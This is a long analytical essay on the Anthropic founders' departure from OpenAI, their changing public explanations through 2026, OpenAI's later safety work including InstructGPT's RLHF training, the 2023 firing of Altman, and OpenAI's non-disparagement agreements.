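Starting a company in 2016 would have avoided strengthening OpenAI. It might not have needed much money at first. Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that his group measured the early scaling trends on models that cost $1,000 to $10,000 to train, about the size of an academic grant. But Google had not yet published the transformer, so the founders would have had to guess what to scale. Some of them were not ready, either. One co-founder spent about six months deciding whether to work on AI at all, partly because few people then thought an engineer without strong mathematics could help with safety. The company might also have struggled to match the large pledges OpenAI attracted in 2015, because OpenAI's founders were better known.

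Brockman tried to recruit Amodei to OpenAI's founding team in 2015, according to To Vima, but Amodei joined only in mid-2016, as an employee. As a co-founder, he might have had a board seat, as Brockman and Sutskever did, and therefore a vote on the company's structure.

Paul Christiano's path is the most serious challenge to the idea that working at OpenAI had to lead to starting a company. He left to do research at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit he founded, which did not build or sell large models, but he still influenced the companies that did. In late 2022 he and an Anthropic co-founder discussed capping model size until researchers had solved certain safety problems. They then replaced the single cap with a series of thresholds, each with its own tests and safeguards. They thought companies would be less willing to adopt a policy that came from a rival, so Christiano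 developed it from outside. Anthropic published its own version within a month or two of his announcement. ARC also housed the evaluation project that became METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities.

Christiano did this without starting another competitor, but he depended on companies to adopt his ideas and could not make them stop at a threshold he proposed. Anthropic was the first company to adopt a scaling policy, so his success was partly due to his former colleagues' decision to found it. Anthropic's board also chose him as one of the Trust's first five trustees, and he stepped down before joining the US government's AI Safety Institute in April 2024.

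Christiano's independence also allowed the OpenAI Foundation to appoint him to its board and safety committee in 2026. It could hardly have appointed the Amodeis, who were running Anthropic.

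## What the leavers said at the time and what they said later

The people who left OpenAI gave the public almost no reasons at first. Dario Amodei has since given several, and they have become harsher. In 2022 he described a research plan that needed its own organisation, and by 2025 he was talking about working for someone who was not honest. Paul Christiano gave different reasons, and we have no good basis for assuming that Jack Clark and Chris Olah share Amodei's.

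### The goodbyes

OpenAI announced Amodei's exit on 29 December 2020 with kind words from both sides. Altman said he was "incredibly thankful" and looked forward to working with the leavers' new project for years to come. Earlier that month, Amodei had told employees at a meeting that he was proud of their work together and that he and OpenAI shared the goal of safe AGI that benefits humanity. The only hint of a motive was that the leavers had told OpenAI their project would "probably focus less on product development and more on research".

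OpenAI wrote the notice and chose which of Amodei's words to print, so it is weak evidence of what he thought. His group privately called the exit talks "The Divorce", which suggests that much of the warmth in the notice was politeness.

The one real difference in the notice is that Amodei's group was planning to do less product work just as OpenAI was tying its safety work more closely to its products. OpenAI used the notice to announce that Mira Murati would take charge of research, product and partnerships together, and that it wanted to integrate research, product and safety more closely. Murati argued that putting models into products was how OpenAI would gain experience of using them safely.

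In *Import AI 230*, the 4 January 2021 issue of his newsletter, Clark (2021) wrote that he had moved on "to work on something new with some colleagues" and that it would be a while before he had much to say about it. He gave no reason for leaving, but said he would keep researching how to assess AI and working on policy with a range of organisations.

Readers in the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* noted that Clark and Olah had also announced their exits on Twitter. One reader took the three departures as a sign that OpenAI was doing more to increase the risk from AI than they had thought, but wanted to see what happened to Christiano's team. Someone replied that Christiano had announced his own departure the day before. OpenAI's notice contained so little information that the reader was guessing at a motive from who had left.

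### Christiano's reasons

Christiano left at the end of January 2021. When he took questions from the public three months later, someone asked whether there was a particular reason so many people had left around the same time.

Christiano answered that he had left largely to do more conceptual and theoretical work on alignment. He had always expected to return to that work, and for various reasons he didn't think OpenAI was the best place to do it. He said he would probably have left sooner if he hadn't had to manage the alignment team after Geoffrey Irving's departure. Irving was at DeepMind by October 2019, so Christiano may have wanted to leave well before OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 or Amodei gave Altman his final conditions.

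Christiano said the timing of his departure was "definitely not a complete coincidence". Many of the colleagues he talked to had left, so he had less to gain by staying and more by talking to people elsewhere. The departures had also led to "a lot of safety-relevant shakeups", and he felt it was an unusually good time to change who managed his team. He admitted that this last reason might have been a rationalisation.

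This is the most informative early account. It also means that Christiano's exit shouldn't count as a second, independent judgment of OpenAI. If he left partly because Amodei's group had left, their reasons for leaving also contributed to his exit, and those reasons might have been anything from safety concerns to a feud with Greg Brockman.

Christiano was reluctant to speak for the others, but said he was still tentatively enthusiastic about OpenAI's work on aligning its most advanced models, and that it seemed a good place for people excited about such work. He also suggested DeepMind, Google and his own new centre. Politeness is a less convincing explanation for sending young researchers to a former employer than for keeping quiet about its faults. At the least, Christiano did not think in 2021 that OpenAI's leaders had made safety work there pointless.

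### The commercial explanation in the press

Journalists were more willing to name a cause. Waters and Kruppa (2021) covered Anthropic's first funding round for the Financial Times on 28 May 2021, in *Rebel AI group raises record cash after machine learning schism*. Two people familiar with the split told them that it "followed differences over the group's direction" after Microsoft's $1 billion investment, as quoted in *Anthropic AI*, Matuschak's page of notes on the company.

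AI Business' *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (2021) appeared five days later. Under the heading "Schism", it described how OpenAI had gradually turned from a nonprofit into a "revenue generator", and called it "something of a Microsoft vassal". It quoted Amodei on what Anthropic hoped to build and its plan to concentrate on research for now, but it did not quote any of the leavers on why they had left. The magazine seems to have inferred from OpenAI's recent history that they left because of its commercial turn.

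The Financial Times account is better evidence because two people who knew about the split spoke to its reporters within six months. But both were anonymous, so they could have been leavers, OpenAI staff or investors, who would have had different reasons to blame Microsoft. "Direction" is also vague, since it could refer to products, safety, or who should run research.

### A research plan that needed its own organisation

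The Amodeis gave a fuller explanation in March 2022, on the Future of Life Institute podcast. The host, Lucas Perry, asked why they had formed Anthropic. Daniela Amodei replied that the founders wanted to make a "focused research bet" with a small group who agreed closely about AI research and safety. Many of them had already worked together at OpenAI, at Google Brain or in academic physics.

Dario Amodei said the leavers were betting that scaling would be a big part of the path to AGI and that safety research should be designed with this in mind. They had been pursuing this bet inside OpenAI, a larger organisation with other interests, but eventually decided it would be better to have an organisation that was devoted to it from "top to bottom" and "could make all its strategic decisions with this bet in mind".

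Neither sibling criticised OpenAI when answering Perry's question. But Dario's remark about strategic decisions was partly about authority, since other people had made those decisions at OpenAI. The remark is a very polite version of the complaint that safety-minded staff could advise the company but couldn't make it follow their advice.

In July 2023 Jeremy Kahn of Fortune asked Amodei why he had left. Amodei said his group had believed in both scaling and safety work "even more so than most people there".

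This was a mild criticism of OpenAI. He was saying that most of his colleagues had held these beliefs less strongly, without criticizing anyone's character. Fortune's editors introduced the interview by saying he had told Kahn about his "concerns with OpenAI", which is stronger than his answer supports.

### What Amodei denied in 2024

On the Lex Fridman Podcast in November 2024, Amodei said, "People say we left because we didn't like the deal with Microsoft. False." He acknowledged that there had been a lot of discussion about exactly how to do the deal. He also denied that the group had left because they disliked commercialisation, saying that they had built GPT-3, the model OpenAI commercialised, and that he had been involved in commercialising it.

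Dario Amodei told Lex Fridman that the real issue was how to develop powerful AI in a way that was cautious, straightforward and honest, and that "builds trust in the organization and in individuals". He wanted safety to be more than "something we say because it helps with recruiting". He said that OpenAI had been coming round to scaling and that safety had always been part of its "messaging". His use of that word suggests that safety played little part in the rest of OpenAI's work.

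He came close to accusing OpenAI's leaders of dishonesty but did not do so: "You might think they're dishonest. Who knows? Maybe you're right, maybe you're not." He said that he did not want to talk about anyone else's vision and that he found the drama "profoundly uninteresting".

He denied that his group left because they disliked the Microsoft deal or selling AI, but he did not deny that they had argued with OpenAI's leaders about the terms of the deal, which he treats as a betrayal in his private notes. So the two people who spoke to the Financial Times could have been right that the split followed disagreements that began after Microsoft invested. He did refute the simpler story that idealists left because OpenAI wanted to make money, and his work on GPT-3 is good evidence against it.

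Amodei's denial was also convenient. By 2024 Anthropic sold its own models and had taken billions of dollars from Amazon and Google, so he would have looked like a hypocrite if he had blamed Microsoft's money or OpenAI's products. The denial also seems to conflict with what his group said in 2020, when they told OpenAI that they would do less product work and his parting memo put public good well ahead of the market. The simplest way to reconcile these statements is that he objected to how much of its effort OpenAI put into products, and to how it made its deals, but not to having products.

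Amodei also gave Fridman a general argument against trying to change a company from within. He called it "incredibly unproductive" to argue with someone else's vision, and said that people who disagree with their boss should leave with people they trust and carry out their own vision. If the new company does well, he argued, others will copy it, and this will change their behaviour more effectively than arguing from within would.

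That is a much stronger claim than anything Christiano said when he left. Christiano thought strong alignment teams inside the leading laboratories were an "unusually unambiguous good thing". Amodei's argument also relies on insiders more than it first appears. He told Fridman that after Anthropic published its responsible scaling policy, individuals at other companies pushed harder for something similar. According to The Decoder, he said in 2025 that the policy "gave those people permission" to argue for such rules. If every worried employee had followed his advice and left, nobody at those companies would have been there to make the argument.

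### From unserious leaders to dishonest ones

In March 2025 Amodei told the Council on Foreign Relations that OpenAI's founders had claimed they would build AI in the right way, but that "we didn't feel that the leadership there was taking these things seriously". He said there were several reasons for this but that he would not go into detail.

In the 2023 Fortune interview, Amodei said his group had stood out for believing in both scaling and safety. He later said OpenAI's leaders had generally accepted scaling, which left safety as the main disagreement. He also blamed the leaders, whereas in the interview he had only compared his group with most of the staff. His later account of scaling fits the other evidence better, because Altman, Brockman and Ilya Sutskever had all backed him when he wanted to make GPT-3 enormous.

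He went further on the Big Technology Podcast, in an interview that premiered on 30 July 2025, according to The Singju Post (2025). The Decoder reports that he attributed his departure to a loss of trust in the leaders' sincerity rather than to technical disagreements. He said it would not work to stay with a boss "whose motivations are not sincere", who was not honest and who "does not truly want to make the world better". Anyone who did so would be contributing to "something bad". Eight months earlier, he had declined to say whether people who suspected dishonesty were right.

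Amodei gave his bluntest explanation in June 2026, when Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him in *Inside the Mind of Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026) what had really happened, "beyond the narrative". He said the group had some disagreements with OpenAI about safety, "but that alone is not sufficient to leave". People at Anthropic disagreed with him too, he said, and the company often did not know whether it was making the right decision. He said it was very hard to stay when you felt that people were not honest and that "their values are not what they say they are", and when you saw "disturbing patterns of behavior".

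Bloomberg also released a shorter Bloomberg Originals film, *Inside Anthropic, the $965 Billion AI Juggernaut*. Its editors cut the phrase about disturbing behaviour, which made his accusation milder. He also seemed surer of himself in the film because they cut his admission that Anthropic struggles with the same decisions.

Business Today summarised the interview with the familiar story that concerns about AI safety and governance had led Amodei and his colleagues to start Anthropic. But in the interview, he had told Chang that disagreements about safety were not enough.

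Amodei's complaint that OpenAI's leaders did not really hold the values they professed is still partly a complaint about safety, because those values were largely about safety. But if his 2026 account is right, he could have stayed at a company whose safety decisions he disliked, provided he believed what its leaders told him. Better formal powers for safety staff might then have mattered less to him than a different chief executive. That is hard to reconcile with his reported demand in 2020 that the safety team be able to block launches, unless he wanted the veto because he no longer trusted Altman.

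Amodei did not name Altman in his answer. When Chang told him, "You don't like Sam", he replied that the people building AI varied widely in how trustworthy they were. He then described Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, as a competitor with whom he had cooperated for years. Amodei said that "we" had disagreements over safety, but he switched to "you" when he turned to dishonesty. This change is a reason to be careful about attributing the charge of dishonesty to Clark and Olah, because Amodei did not claim that every co-founder had thought OpenAI's leaders dishonest.

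### Which reasons lasted

The public explanations for the exit of Anthropic's founders changed as follows.

| Reason | 2020 to 2023 | 2024 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| More research, less product work | What the group told OpenAI, according to its notice (2020) | Dropped; Dario Amodei stresses that he helped to commercialise GPT-3 |
| Scaling and safety must go together | Both Amodeis (2022), Dario (2023) | Dario (2024, 2025), who adds that OpenAI's leaders were coming to accept scaling |
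| A separate organisation with its own vision | Both Amodeis (2022) | Dario (2024, 2026) |
| OpenAI's leaders did not take safety seriously enough | Absent | Dario, as a hint (2024) and then openly (2025) |
| OpenAI's leaders were not honest | Absent | Dario, as a possibility (2024) and then as a reason for leaving (2025, 2026) |

Both at the time and later, the leavers said that they believed scaling and safety belong together and that they wanted an organisation built around a shared vision. These reasons are probably true, but they reveal little about OpenAI, because almost anyone who starts a company has a vision that their old employer did not fully share. The leavers gave the reasons that would have been most informative to outsiders about OpenAI roughly four years after they left.

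Trust is a partial exception. In 2023 Amodei told Fortune that the members of his group "really trusted each other", and in 2026 he told Chang that he had not trusted people at OpenAI. The two statements are consistent, but a listener in 2023 could only have wondered why he mentioned trust, not worked out whom the leavers distrusted or why.

### Why the account changed

Some of the change came from the interviewers' questions. Perry asked why the group had founded Anthropic, which invited an answer about plans. Kahn and Fridman asked why Amodei had left, and Chang asked what lay behind the official story. But the questions can't explain all of it, because Kahn's was as direct as Fridman's and Amodei answered it much more gently.

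Courtesy is a good explanation for the leavers' vagueness in the first few months. People seldom criticize an employer when they leave, and Amodei's group had friends who were staying. The leavers may also have hoped for the "collaborative relationship" that Altman had mentioned. Courtesy is less convincing as time passes, and it hardly explains why Amodei was still vague with the Council on Foreign Relations in 2025, when he was already accusing OpenAI's leaders of not taking safety seriously.

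Legal caution would explain that vagueness better. He said there were reasons he would not go into, and even in 2026 he accused only "someone" or "they". A chief executive who calls a named competitor dishonest risks a lawsuit, and OpenAI may also have limited what former staff could say. Caution can explain why he left out names and incidents, but he could have said in 2022 that he had lost trust in OpenAI's leaders without mentioning either.

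OpenAI's board fired Altman in November 2023 after complaints about his honesty, and this may also have encouraged Amodei to see his own earlier quarrels with Altman as being about honesty. All his public remarks about dishonesty came after the firing. His private notes from his years at OpenAI already record occasions when he thought Altman had misled him, so he did not invent the distrust in hindsight. But he may now remember it as a more decisive reason for leaving than it was, because later events seemed to prove it right.

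Rivalry is the strongest reason for caution about the later accounts, because saying that people left OpenAI over untrustworthy leaders helps Anthropic sell its models. Anthropic had no product in early 2021, but by 2026 it was competing with OpenAI for customers, staff and investors. According to the Wall Street Journal account in To Vima, Anthropic's staff describe its brand strategy as presenting the company as the "healthy alternative" to its rivals, and the company had run Super Bowl advertisements attacking OpenAI's decision to put advertising in its chatbot. In the Bloomberg interview, Amodei said that business customers "care a lot about trust", and that the market and public opinion would decide between the two companies.

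Rivalry also partly explains why his emphasis changed when he talked about competitors. In 2024 he said that other companies copied good practices because the practices worked, and that it did not matter who won. In 2026 he still talked about companies inspiring one another, but he added that the trustworthy ones should act together and leave the untrustworthy ones little choice but to adopt the same standards. He did not say which companies he considered untrustworthy, though he had explained earlier in the interview why he had not trusted OpenAI.

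A witness with no competing company would help to settle how much of this is salesmanship. None of Anthropic's seven co-founders qualifies, because all of them still worked there in June 2026. Christiano can help only a little. His 2021 explanation does not accuse anyone of dishonesty, and he later agreed to join OpenAI's board, but he was not the person bargaining with Altman over contracts and promotions, so he may have had fewer chances to find out whether Altman kept his word.

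Amodei probably distrusted Altman in 2020, and he left this out of his early explanations to be courteous and cautious. It is less certain that distrust mattered more to him than the argument over safety, since he began saying so publicly only when his company had something to gain from it.

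## What changed at OpenAI after they left

What OpenAI did after Dario Amodei's group resigned can be examined without relying on his memory. If the group had been restraining the company, it should have become less careful without them. Between January 2021 and November 2023, OpenAI's alignment team continued and apparently grew. But most of OpenAI's interpretability research stopped, and directors learned from social media that the company had launched ChatGPT. The board eventually fired Sam Altman but had to take him back within days.

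### Who took over

Mira Murati's new job combined safety, which Daniela Amodei had overseen, with research, products and partnerships. In OpenAI's December 2020 notice, Altman said the company's focus on research, especially safety research, had "never been stronger", even as he announced that several people who did that research were leaving.

A reasonable argument for Murati's combined post is that safety researchers who work under the head of products have a better chance of getting their methods into what the company sells. But when a safety check would delay a launch, the same executive has to argue both sides. By her own account, Murati sided with safety at least once, in the dispute over GPT-4 Turbo's safety review.

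Jan Leike succeeded Paul Christiano at OpenAI. When a reader of the forum thread *Dario Amodei leaves OpenAI* wondered what alignment research the company still had, someone replied that Leike had just joined to lead it. Both men had helped invent RLHF and co-wrote the 2017 paper on it.

### What continued and what stopped

Jacob Hilton's August 2022 post, *Common misconceptions about OpenAI*, is the best inside account of the next two years. Hilton denied that most of the alignment staff had gone to Anthropic. At the end of 2020, the main alignment team had seven members, not counting interpretability staff. Four were still at OpenAI twenty months later, and none of the seven was at Anthropic.

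Hilton estimated that OpenAI now had about 100 researchers working on capabilities, 30 on alignment and 15 on policy. The policy researchers included a governance team that advised the company's leaders on avoiding existential risk, so policy work had continued after Jack Clark's departure, at least as research and advice. Ilya Sutskever had recently started spending half his time on safety.

Some commenters on *Common misconceptions about OpenAI* thought these figures made the company look better than it should. One guessed that OpenAI had the equivalent of about ten people working full time on safety, because much of what Hilton counted as alignment seemed to them to be capabilities research. Another called the count of seven literally true but misleading. As they understood it, many of the people who left with Amodei cared about safety but worked as engineers or in other roles, so a count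 of the alignment team left them out.

The second objection matters more for judging whether the people who left had restrained OpenAI. An engineer who questions a launch may do more to slow it than a researcher on a separate alignment team. A former employee wrote in the same discussion that "plenty of safety-focused folk pushed back on various accelerating decisions", and that this was ultimately related to many departures. People hired to replace them could have had the same skills without raising the same objections.

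Interpretability research was OpenAI's clearest loss. Chris Olah had led it, and Hilton confirmed that most of it stopped after the split. Several of Olah's team members stayed, but most of those moved to other work. OpenAI was growing, so it could presumably have afforded to continue the research. Hilton also believed that managers left the choice of research directions largely to researchers and would have welcomed anyone talented who wanted to lead a new alignment effort. If so, the work probably stopped because Olah left, which suggests that his presence had made a difference. The loss to the field was smaller than the loss to OpenAI because Olah continued interpretability research at Anthropic.

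Staff who stayed could still influence some research. WebGPT, a project that trained GPT-3 to answer questions by searching the web, alarmed several commenters, who thought it unwise to let a model learn by acting on the internet. One person who had taken part in informal discussions of the risk said the case against the project had seemed very weak, and believed a strong case would probably have stopped it. But the same person thought OpenAI was fairly likely to do other risky things despite good arguments against them.

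Altman and Murati reviewed a draft of Hilton's post, which is a reason to treat his praise more cautiously than his headcounts. Even then, he wanted OpenAI to put more of its effort into alignment, and guessed that, if forced to choose, he would rather it slowed its capabilities work than sped it up. In March 2026 he added that many of his claims about OpenAI were no longer true and that he no longer held many of the opinions, and warned that its leaders had a strong tendency to make misleading statements.

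### InstructGPT

The alignment team's best-known result from this period was InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that follows instructions. GPT-3 was trained to predict text from the internet, which is different from doing what a user wants. In Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022), Leike gave the example of asking a model to explain the Moon landing to a six-year-old. GPT-3 might offer to explain gravity, relativity and the Big Bang, as if continuing a list on a web page. InstructGPT replied that people went to the Moon, took pictures and sent them back to Earth.

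Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how they used RLHF to produce it with the help of about 40 contractors:

1. Contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them. This stage used about 13,000 prompts, some from OpenAI's customers and some from the contractors.
2. For another 33,000 prompts, contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers from best to worst. A ranking of nine answers gives 36 pairs to learn from. A separate reward model learned to give each answer a score that would predict people's choices.
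3. GPT-3 practised on 31,000 customer prompts and learned to write answers that the reward model scored highly. A penalty discouraged it from drifting too far from the model trained in the first stage, because a model that chases a score too hard can learn to exploit mistakes in the scoring.

If two answers have scores r₁ and r₂, the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person prefers the first is:

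P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂))

Equal scores give 50 percent, and a lead of one point gives about 73 percent.

Contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT's answers to those of GPT-3, which had the same 175 billion parameters, 85 percent of the time, and 71 percent of the time when GPT-3's prompt included examples to help it follow instructions. They even preferred answers from an InstructGPT with only 1.3 billion parameters to those of the full GPT-3. The training for the final version of the largest InstructGPT used less than 2 percent of the computing power that had gone into GPT-3.

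Contractors who had not produced any of the training data had similar preferences. Most of the test prompts came from people already using earlier versions of InstructGPT, which could have favoured the new model. But the results changed little on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3.

The people who left deserve part of the credit. Christiano and Amanda Askell are among the paper's authors, for work they did before leaving. When OpenAI made InstructGPT its default language model in January 2022, it said that customers had been able to use test versions for more than a year, so the first of these appeared around the time of the departures or earlier. The research used prompts that customers had sent to versions trained only on written demonstrations, so the team probably added the reward model to the product later, under Leike and his co-lead, Ryan Lowe.

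### Safety or product

InstructGPT was safer than GPT-3 in some ways, though it was no less biased. When a task required it to stick to a given text, it made things up 21 percent of the time, compared with 41 percent for GPT-3. It also produced toxic text about a quarter less often when the prompt told it to be respectful. This advantage disappeared without that request, and when a prompt asked for toxic text, InstructGPT was much more toxic than GPT-3.

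The model produced more toxic text when asked to because the researchers had trained it to follow instructions more closely. They told contractors to prioritize helpfulness to the user during training, and truthfulness and harmlessness only in the final evaluations. They wrote that perhaps the model's greatest limitation was that it would follow harmful instructions, and they left teaching it to refuse for later work.

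One critic discussing Hilton's post thought the main purpose of InstructGPT was to make OpenAI's service more useful and earn more money. Someone replied that several InstructGPT authors, including the first two, cared a great deal about safety, and that it was uncharitable to assume they wanted to boost capabilities. The critic admitted that guessing at motives was "iffy", but said motives mattered because they would affect what these people did with much more powerful AI.

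Ouyang and colleagues had a safety argument for making a product better. If aligning a model makes it worse at other tasks, companies have a reason to sell the unaligned version, so they are more likely to adopt a method that barely reduces performance. They also saw RLHF as a building block for supervising AI smarter than people, and thought they would learn more from real customers than from laboratory exercises. They admitted that this approach did not directly address problems that would appear only in superhuman systems.

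InstructGPT is good evidence that alignment work continued at OpenAI. OpenAI described it as the first time it had applied its alignment research to its product, which had been one of Christiano's main hopes for working inside a laboratory. But a company with no interest in catastrophic risk would also have wanted InstructGPT for commercial reasons, so it is poor evidence that OpenAI would accept a loss for the sake of safety. Interpretability work, which had no obvious commercial use in 2021, largely stopped.

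### The launch of ChatGPT

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Helen Toner, then a director, later testified that the board learned of the launch from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies* (2026). Another director, Shivon Zilis, said the board "voiced extreme concern" that it had heard nothing from the company beforehand, Khaleej Times reported. Both testified in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. Zilis works for one of Musk's companies and has four children with him, but Toner has no such ties and gave a similar account.

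The directors complained that they had not been kept informed, which doesn't establish that ChatGPT was unsafe to release. By 2023 OpenAI also had its deployment safety board, whose review process was more formal than the one used for GPT-3's first customers. Toner testified that the safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time, according to Robertson, Lopatto and Field (2026), in *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman’s battle*.

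Amodei's group might have argued for a delay. By his account, Anthropic held back its own first model for about six months. But the same people were still at OpenAI in June 2020 and did not prevent it from starting to sell access to GPT-3.

A simple comparison of the years before and after they left can't isolate the effect of the departures, because OpenAI also changed in many other ways. It had about 100 employees in early 2019 and, judging by Hilton's figures, nearly 300 by August 2022. Many of the new employees joined after it had begun selling products. Microsoft invested another $10 billion in 2023. Rosie Campbell, who worked on safety at OpenAI, testified that she saw the company shift its focus from research toward commercial products, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). That shift had started before the departures, since OpenAI licensed GPT-3 to Microsoft in September 2020.

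The staff who left also added to the pressure on OpenAI from outside. Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026) suggests that the generative AI boom might not have come so quickly without the rivalry between the two companies. If OpenAI hurried more after 2021, the reason may have been that Amodei's group no longer restrained it, that the group now competed with it, or that it had gained customers. The departures may also have made some of those who stayed more careful. Sutskever turned to safety after the group left, and in 2023 he and Leike became leaders of the new Superalignment team.

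### The board fires Altman

The departures also changed the board, which Karnofsky left in 2021. A commenter on Hilton's post recalled Karnofsky saying that he had to give up his seat because Daniela Amodei's move to Anthropic created a conflict of interest. Toner, a Georgetown University researcher with ties to Open Philanthropy, joined that September, probably in his place. Open Philanthropy's influence on the board may therefore have continued after its grant ended and Karnofsky left.

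Anthropic's existence made a safety-minded director like Toner easier to distrust, because admiring the leavers' approach could now look like favouring a competitor. In October 2023 she published an article that criticised OpenAI and, as Sutskever remembered it, praised Anthropic. In the *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, he called this "not far from obviously inappropriate" for a director and said he had at one point supported removing her. OpenAI's lawyer had asked him about Toner's link to Open Philanthropy, Karnofsky's marriage and the Amodeis' company before turning to the article.

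Sutskever had been waiting for a time when most directors were "not obviously friendly" with Altman. Several directors left in quick succession, including Zilis, who served from 2020 to 2023, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman*. The remaining board members were Altman, Greg Brockman, Sutskever and three independent directors: Toner, the technology entrepreneur Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo, the head of the question-and-answer site Quora.

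On 17 November 2023, OpenAI (2023) announced that its board had removed Altman because he had not been "consistently candid" with directors, which had hindered the board's work. The board also removed Brockman as chairman and made Murati interim chief executive. McCauley later testified that directors had real doubts about whether they could trust what Altman told them.

The board had the binding power that Amodei had lacked, and used it to fire Altman. Four days later, after a staff revolt and heavy pressure from investors, Altman was back and most of the directors who had fired him were leaving (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). Altman has said that the board could legally fire him but that "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this a governance failure (California Insider, *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk*).

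Outsiders' formal power did not work much better than staff influence, partly because it depended on staff. The three independent directors held only half the board seats, so they needed Sutskever's vote. Most of the screenshots in his case against Altman came from Murati. Murati then pressed the directors for a fuller justification and wanted Altman back, and Sutskever signed the petition to reinstate him.

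In 2017, staff who talked about resigning had helped to defeat the plan to sell AGI to governments. In 2023, employees used the same kind of pressure to restore the chief executive, though Sutskever had not expected them to "feel strongly either way". They could threaten to leave whether or not doing so served safety, and by then many owned valuable shares.

The directors also made mistakes that another board might avoid. Sutskever thought the directors had rushed because they were inexperienced in board matters, and Murati said they had not followed a process that people could trust. The board gave the public one sentence about candour and no examples. Sutskever recalled that when executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed if Altman did not return, Toner replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission. Her reply was a defensible reading of a charter that puts humanity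 first, but it was unlikely to persuade people whose jobs were at stake.

No particular AI model was at issue, so the crisis doesn't show whether the board could have stopped a dangerous launch. Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* reports that former directors cited a pattern of behaviour involving Altman's "honesty, candor and resistance to board oversight" as their reason for removing him. Blocking one product would have provoked less opposition than removing a popular chief executive. But the directors would have had to know about the product in time, and they had not been told about ChatGPT.

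The board also lost some of its expertise as a result of the attempt. Toner and McCauley resigned, and Campbell testified that their replacements did not have the same kind of safety experience.

### The proposal to merge with Anthropic

During the weekend after the firing, OpenAI's directors talked to the people who had left three years earlier. Sutskever testified that there was a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership. He did not know whether Toner or Anthropic had made the first contact. He then joined a call with Dario and Daniela Amodei and at least one other person from Anthropic, who were excited by the idea but raised practical obstacles.

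Sutskever was "very unhappy" about the proposal. He remembered the other directors as much more supportive, Toner most of all. Toner has publicly denied this. In a post quoted in Marketing AI Institute's *OpenAI’s Bombshell Deposition*, she wrote that she had not made the call happen and that Sutskever was wrong about the other directors' support. The Information reported at the time that the board had approached Dario Amodei, which makes it more likely that the idea began at OpenAI.

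The talks ended quickly. Sutskever said he did not know what the obstacles were. Microsoft's reported veto over mergers would have been an obvious one, and Anthropic had its own investors to satisfy.

A merger would have given Amodei far more authority at OpenAI than he had asked for in 2020. He could be a candidate partly because he had left and built his own company. But Sutskever, who had written the case for firing Altman, did not want the merger, and the Amodeis would have taken charge of a staff that was about to demand Altman's return.

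## What the leavers did not say in public, and what that cost

When OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023, the public had heard almost nothing about Dario Amodei's quarrels with him. The New York Times then reported, in a passage Willison quotes, that Amodei's group had once gone to the board to try to push Altman out. It didn't report what they had told the directors, and outsiders didn't learn such details until 2025 and 2026.

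### What outsiders could know, and when

| What happened | When | Detailed public account |
|---|---|---|
| Executives discussed selling AGI to governments | Late 2017 | Spring 2026, in the Wall Street Journal and The New Yorker |
| Holden Karnofsky objected to the capped-profit structure | About 2019 | April 2026, in The New Yorker |
| Amodei found that Microsoft could block a merger | June 2019 | April 2026, in The New Yorker |
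| Amodei asked to run all research and have Greg Brockman fired | Undated, by 2020 | Late 2025, in Ilya Sutskever's testimony |
| Amodei asked for a safety-team veto over launches | 2020 | September 2026, in The Atlantic |

Karen Hao first raised the subject in her 2025 book *Empire of AI*. Nolan (2025), in *New ‘OpenAI Files’ report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, notes that in the book the Amodeis describe Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". Nolan was covering a collection of documents by two watchdog groups, who had gathered complaints about OpenAI, most of them already public, from lawsuits, press reports and open letters.

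Elon Musk's lawsuit made more of OpenAI's internal disputes public. Sutskever's deposition was released two years after the firing he described, and Drew reported on it that week. At the 2026 trial, Musk's lawyers used testimony from Sutskever, Mira Murati and Helen Toner to attack Altman's credibility, according to Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026). The jury still sided with OpenAI, as KTVU's *Live updates* (2026) reported. Musk owns a competing AI company, and his lawyers were choosing evidence to win a case about OpenAI's nonprofit status, so the public learned about the disputes largely as a by-product.

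Amodei's private notes took the longest to become public. He left OpenAI in December 2020, and on 6 April 2026, more than five years later, Semafor reported on the New Yorker investigation that described the notes.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 Vox journalist Kelsey Piper revealed one way that OpenAI kept former staff quiet. The company gave departing staff an agreement in which they promised never to criticise it (quoted in Willison 2024). Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many people this was probably worth millions of dollars.

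*Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, a forum post from the following weeks, reproduces the main clauses. People who broke the agreement were liable for any damage OpenAI suffered, without limit. They also had to keep the agreement secret "now and forever". Because of this secrecy, outsiders could not tell a former employee who had no complaints from one who had signed away the right to make them.

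The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed, but the figure is rough because the writers' list of former staff was incomplete and they did not know how many people on it had signed. The writers also thought a clause about interfering with OpenAI's business relationships banned almost anything that could hurt the company. Jacob Hilton, who had signed one of the agreements, argued that the clause was only meant to stop people from stealing those relationships, and the writers conceded that he might be right.

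Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned in April 2024, refused to sign. He put nearly $2 million at risk, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. Zvi writes in *OpenAI* that this was 85 percent of the Kokotajlo family's net worth.

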